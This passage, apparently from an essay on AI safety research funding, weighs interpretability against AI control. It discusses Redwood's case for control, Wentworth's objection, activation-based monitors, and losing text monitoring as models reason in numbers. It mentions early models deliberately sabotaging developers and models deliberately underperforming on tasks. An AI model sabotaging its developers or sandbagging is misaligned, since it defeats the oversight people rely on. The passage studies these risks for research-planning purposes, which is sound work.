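Private investors have put far more into one company, Goodfire. It raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). B Capital led that round, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. The $5 billion or more that OpenAI later considered paying was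 at least four times that valuation.

Goodfire's two funding rounds total $200 million, more than three times the combined initial budgets of Open Philanthropy's call and the Alignment Project. The difference in research spending is smaller than this, because Goodfire also has to build and sell a product, and investors' money can last for several years. But the two grant programmes also cover many subjects besides interpretability.

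Investors also have different reasons for spending. A Menlo Ventures investor said that Goodfire would help businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. Customers may pay for tools that explain very little of a network, so Goodfire's high valuation is only weak evidence that investors expect anyone to understand a whole model.

### Whether to move money into control

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for more work on control in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They say developers should make sure their models could not cause a catastrophe even if the models tried. Developers can test this by assuming the worst about a model's aims, so they do not first need to find out what those aims are. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control is achievable without a fundamental breakthrough, at least for models that are not vastly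 more capable than people.

The argument for funding control is strong when deadlines are short, because a laboratory that is already using a model it does not understand needs safeguards now. The argument weakens as models become more capable, because people find it harder to foresee what a model could do and to test the safeguards realistically.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the opposite case in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects developers to ask early powerful models how to align much stronger ones, receive research that looks right but is wrong, and act on it. He thinks this is a greater danger than an early model deliberately sabotaging its developers. Control might stop the sabotage without preventing this mistake.

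If Wentworth is right, funders should spend less on control, but they should not necessarily move that money to interpretability. A tool that shows a model is honest would not show that the model's research is correct, because an honest model can still be wrong. Interpretability would help with Wentworth's problem only if it taught people enough about how networks work to judge the research themselves, which is closer to Gao's goal than to building a monitor for deception.

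A more practical objection is that researchers may not be able to change fields as quickly as funders can. A funder can move a grant between interpretability and control in a day, but researchers who move outside the areas that suit their skills may take much longer to become as useful as they were before. Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers have only a limited advantage in control as a whole, but that their skills are especially useful for a few tasks. They can use a model's activations to build monitors that need little compute, and they can investigate behaviour that other safeguards have flagged. They may also be able to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a task.

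Control may also depend more on interpretability as models change. The team expects developers eventually to adopt models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave little text to monitor. It considers finding a replacement a high priority, such as a way to translate those numbers into ordinary language. Natural language autoencoders attempt something similar, but the details they invent would be a serious problem in a safeguard. Cutting this research to pay for better text monitors could save money but make control much weaker later.

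The case for moving money is therefore strongest for ambitious projects that would produce nothing useful for control if they failed, and weaker for work on probes and other internal monitors.

### Why the laboratories moved the same way

The shifts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic look like two expert judgements against full reverse engineering. How much weight a forecaster should give them depends on why the shifts happened.

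Both teams had worked on sparse autoencoders and knew their weaknesses, so they may have responded to the same evidence. If so, a forecaster can learn little from the second shift beyond what the experiments already showed.

Deadlines are another explanation, one that fits Anthropic better than Nanda's team. Even researchers certain that full reverse engineering would succeed in fifteen years might set it aside to investigate this year's incidents. Nanda's team would want short feedback loops anyway, so its choice depends less on deadlines.

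Imitation may also have played a part. Nanda's team published its reasons and encouraged others to follow, and Anthropic's priorities changed over the following year. But Anthropic could also have reached the same conclusion independently and more slowly. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if laboratories recorded their reasons before learning what their competitors had decided.

The shifts are weak evidence of an intrinsic limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory under this much pressure would turn to urgent work 80% of the time if the limits were intrinsic and 60% of the time if they were methodological. One shift would then raise the probability of intrinsic limits from 50% to 57%. A second, independent shift would raise it to 64%, but if the second laboratory copied the first, it should stay at 57%.

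The field could become too narrow even if each laboratory has chosen well for itself. A laboratory gets most of the benefit from explaining one of its own incidents, but a general method for understanding networks would help its competitors as much as itself. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to hope that someone else will pay for the general method. Kitcher's chemists similarly narrowed their field when they all chose the most promising technique.

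Some researchers, including Gao at OpenAI, Cammarata at Goodfire and those at ARC, still pursue the more ambitious goals, but their work is less secure than it looks. Goodfire has to please customers, and its agreement with OpenAI gives its researchers urgent training problems to work on. OpenAI could also change its priorities after another serious incident, as Anthropic has.

Foundations and governments are better placed than laboratories to protect long-term work, because they have no models to release or incidents to explain. But the size of their grants limits which projects they can protect. A grant of £1 million could support a few researchers for several years on mathematics or tiny networks like those in AlgZoo, but it would cover little of the computing power needed to train a large sparse model. To support that training, a funder would have to make a few much larger grants or persuade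 a laboratory to donate the computing power.
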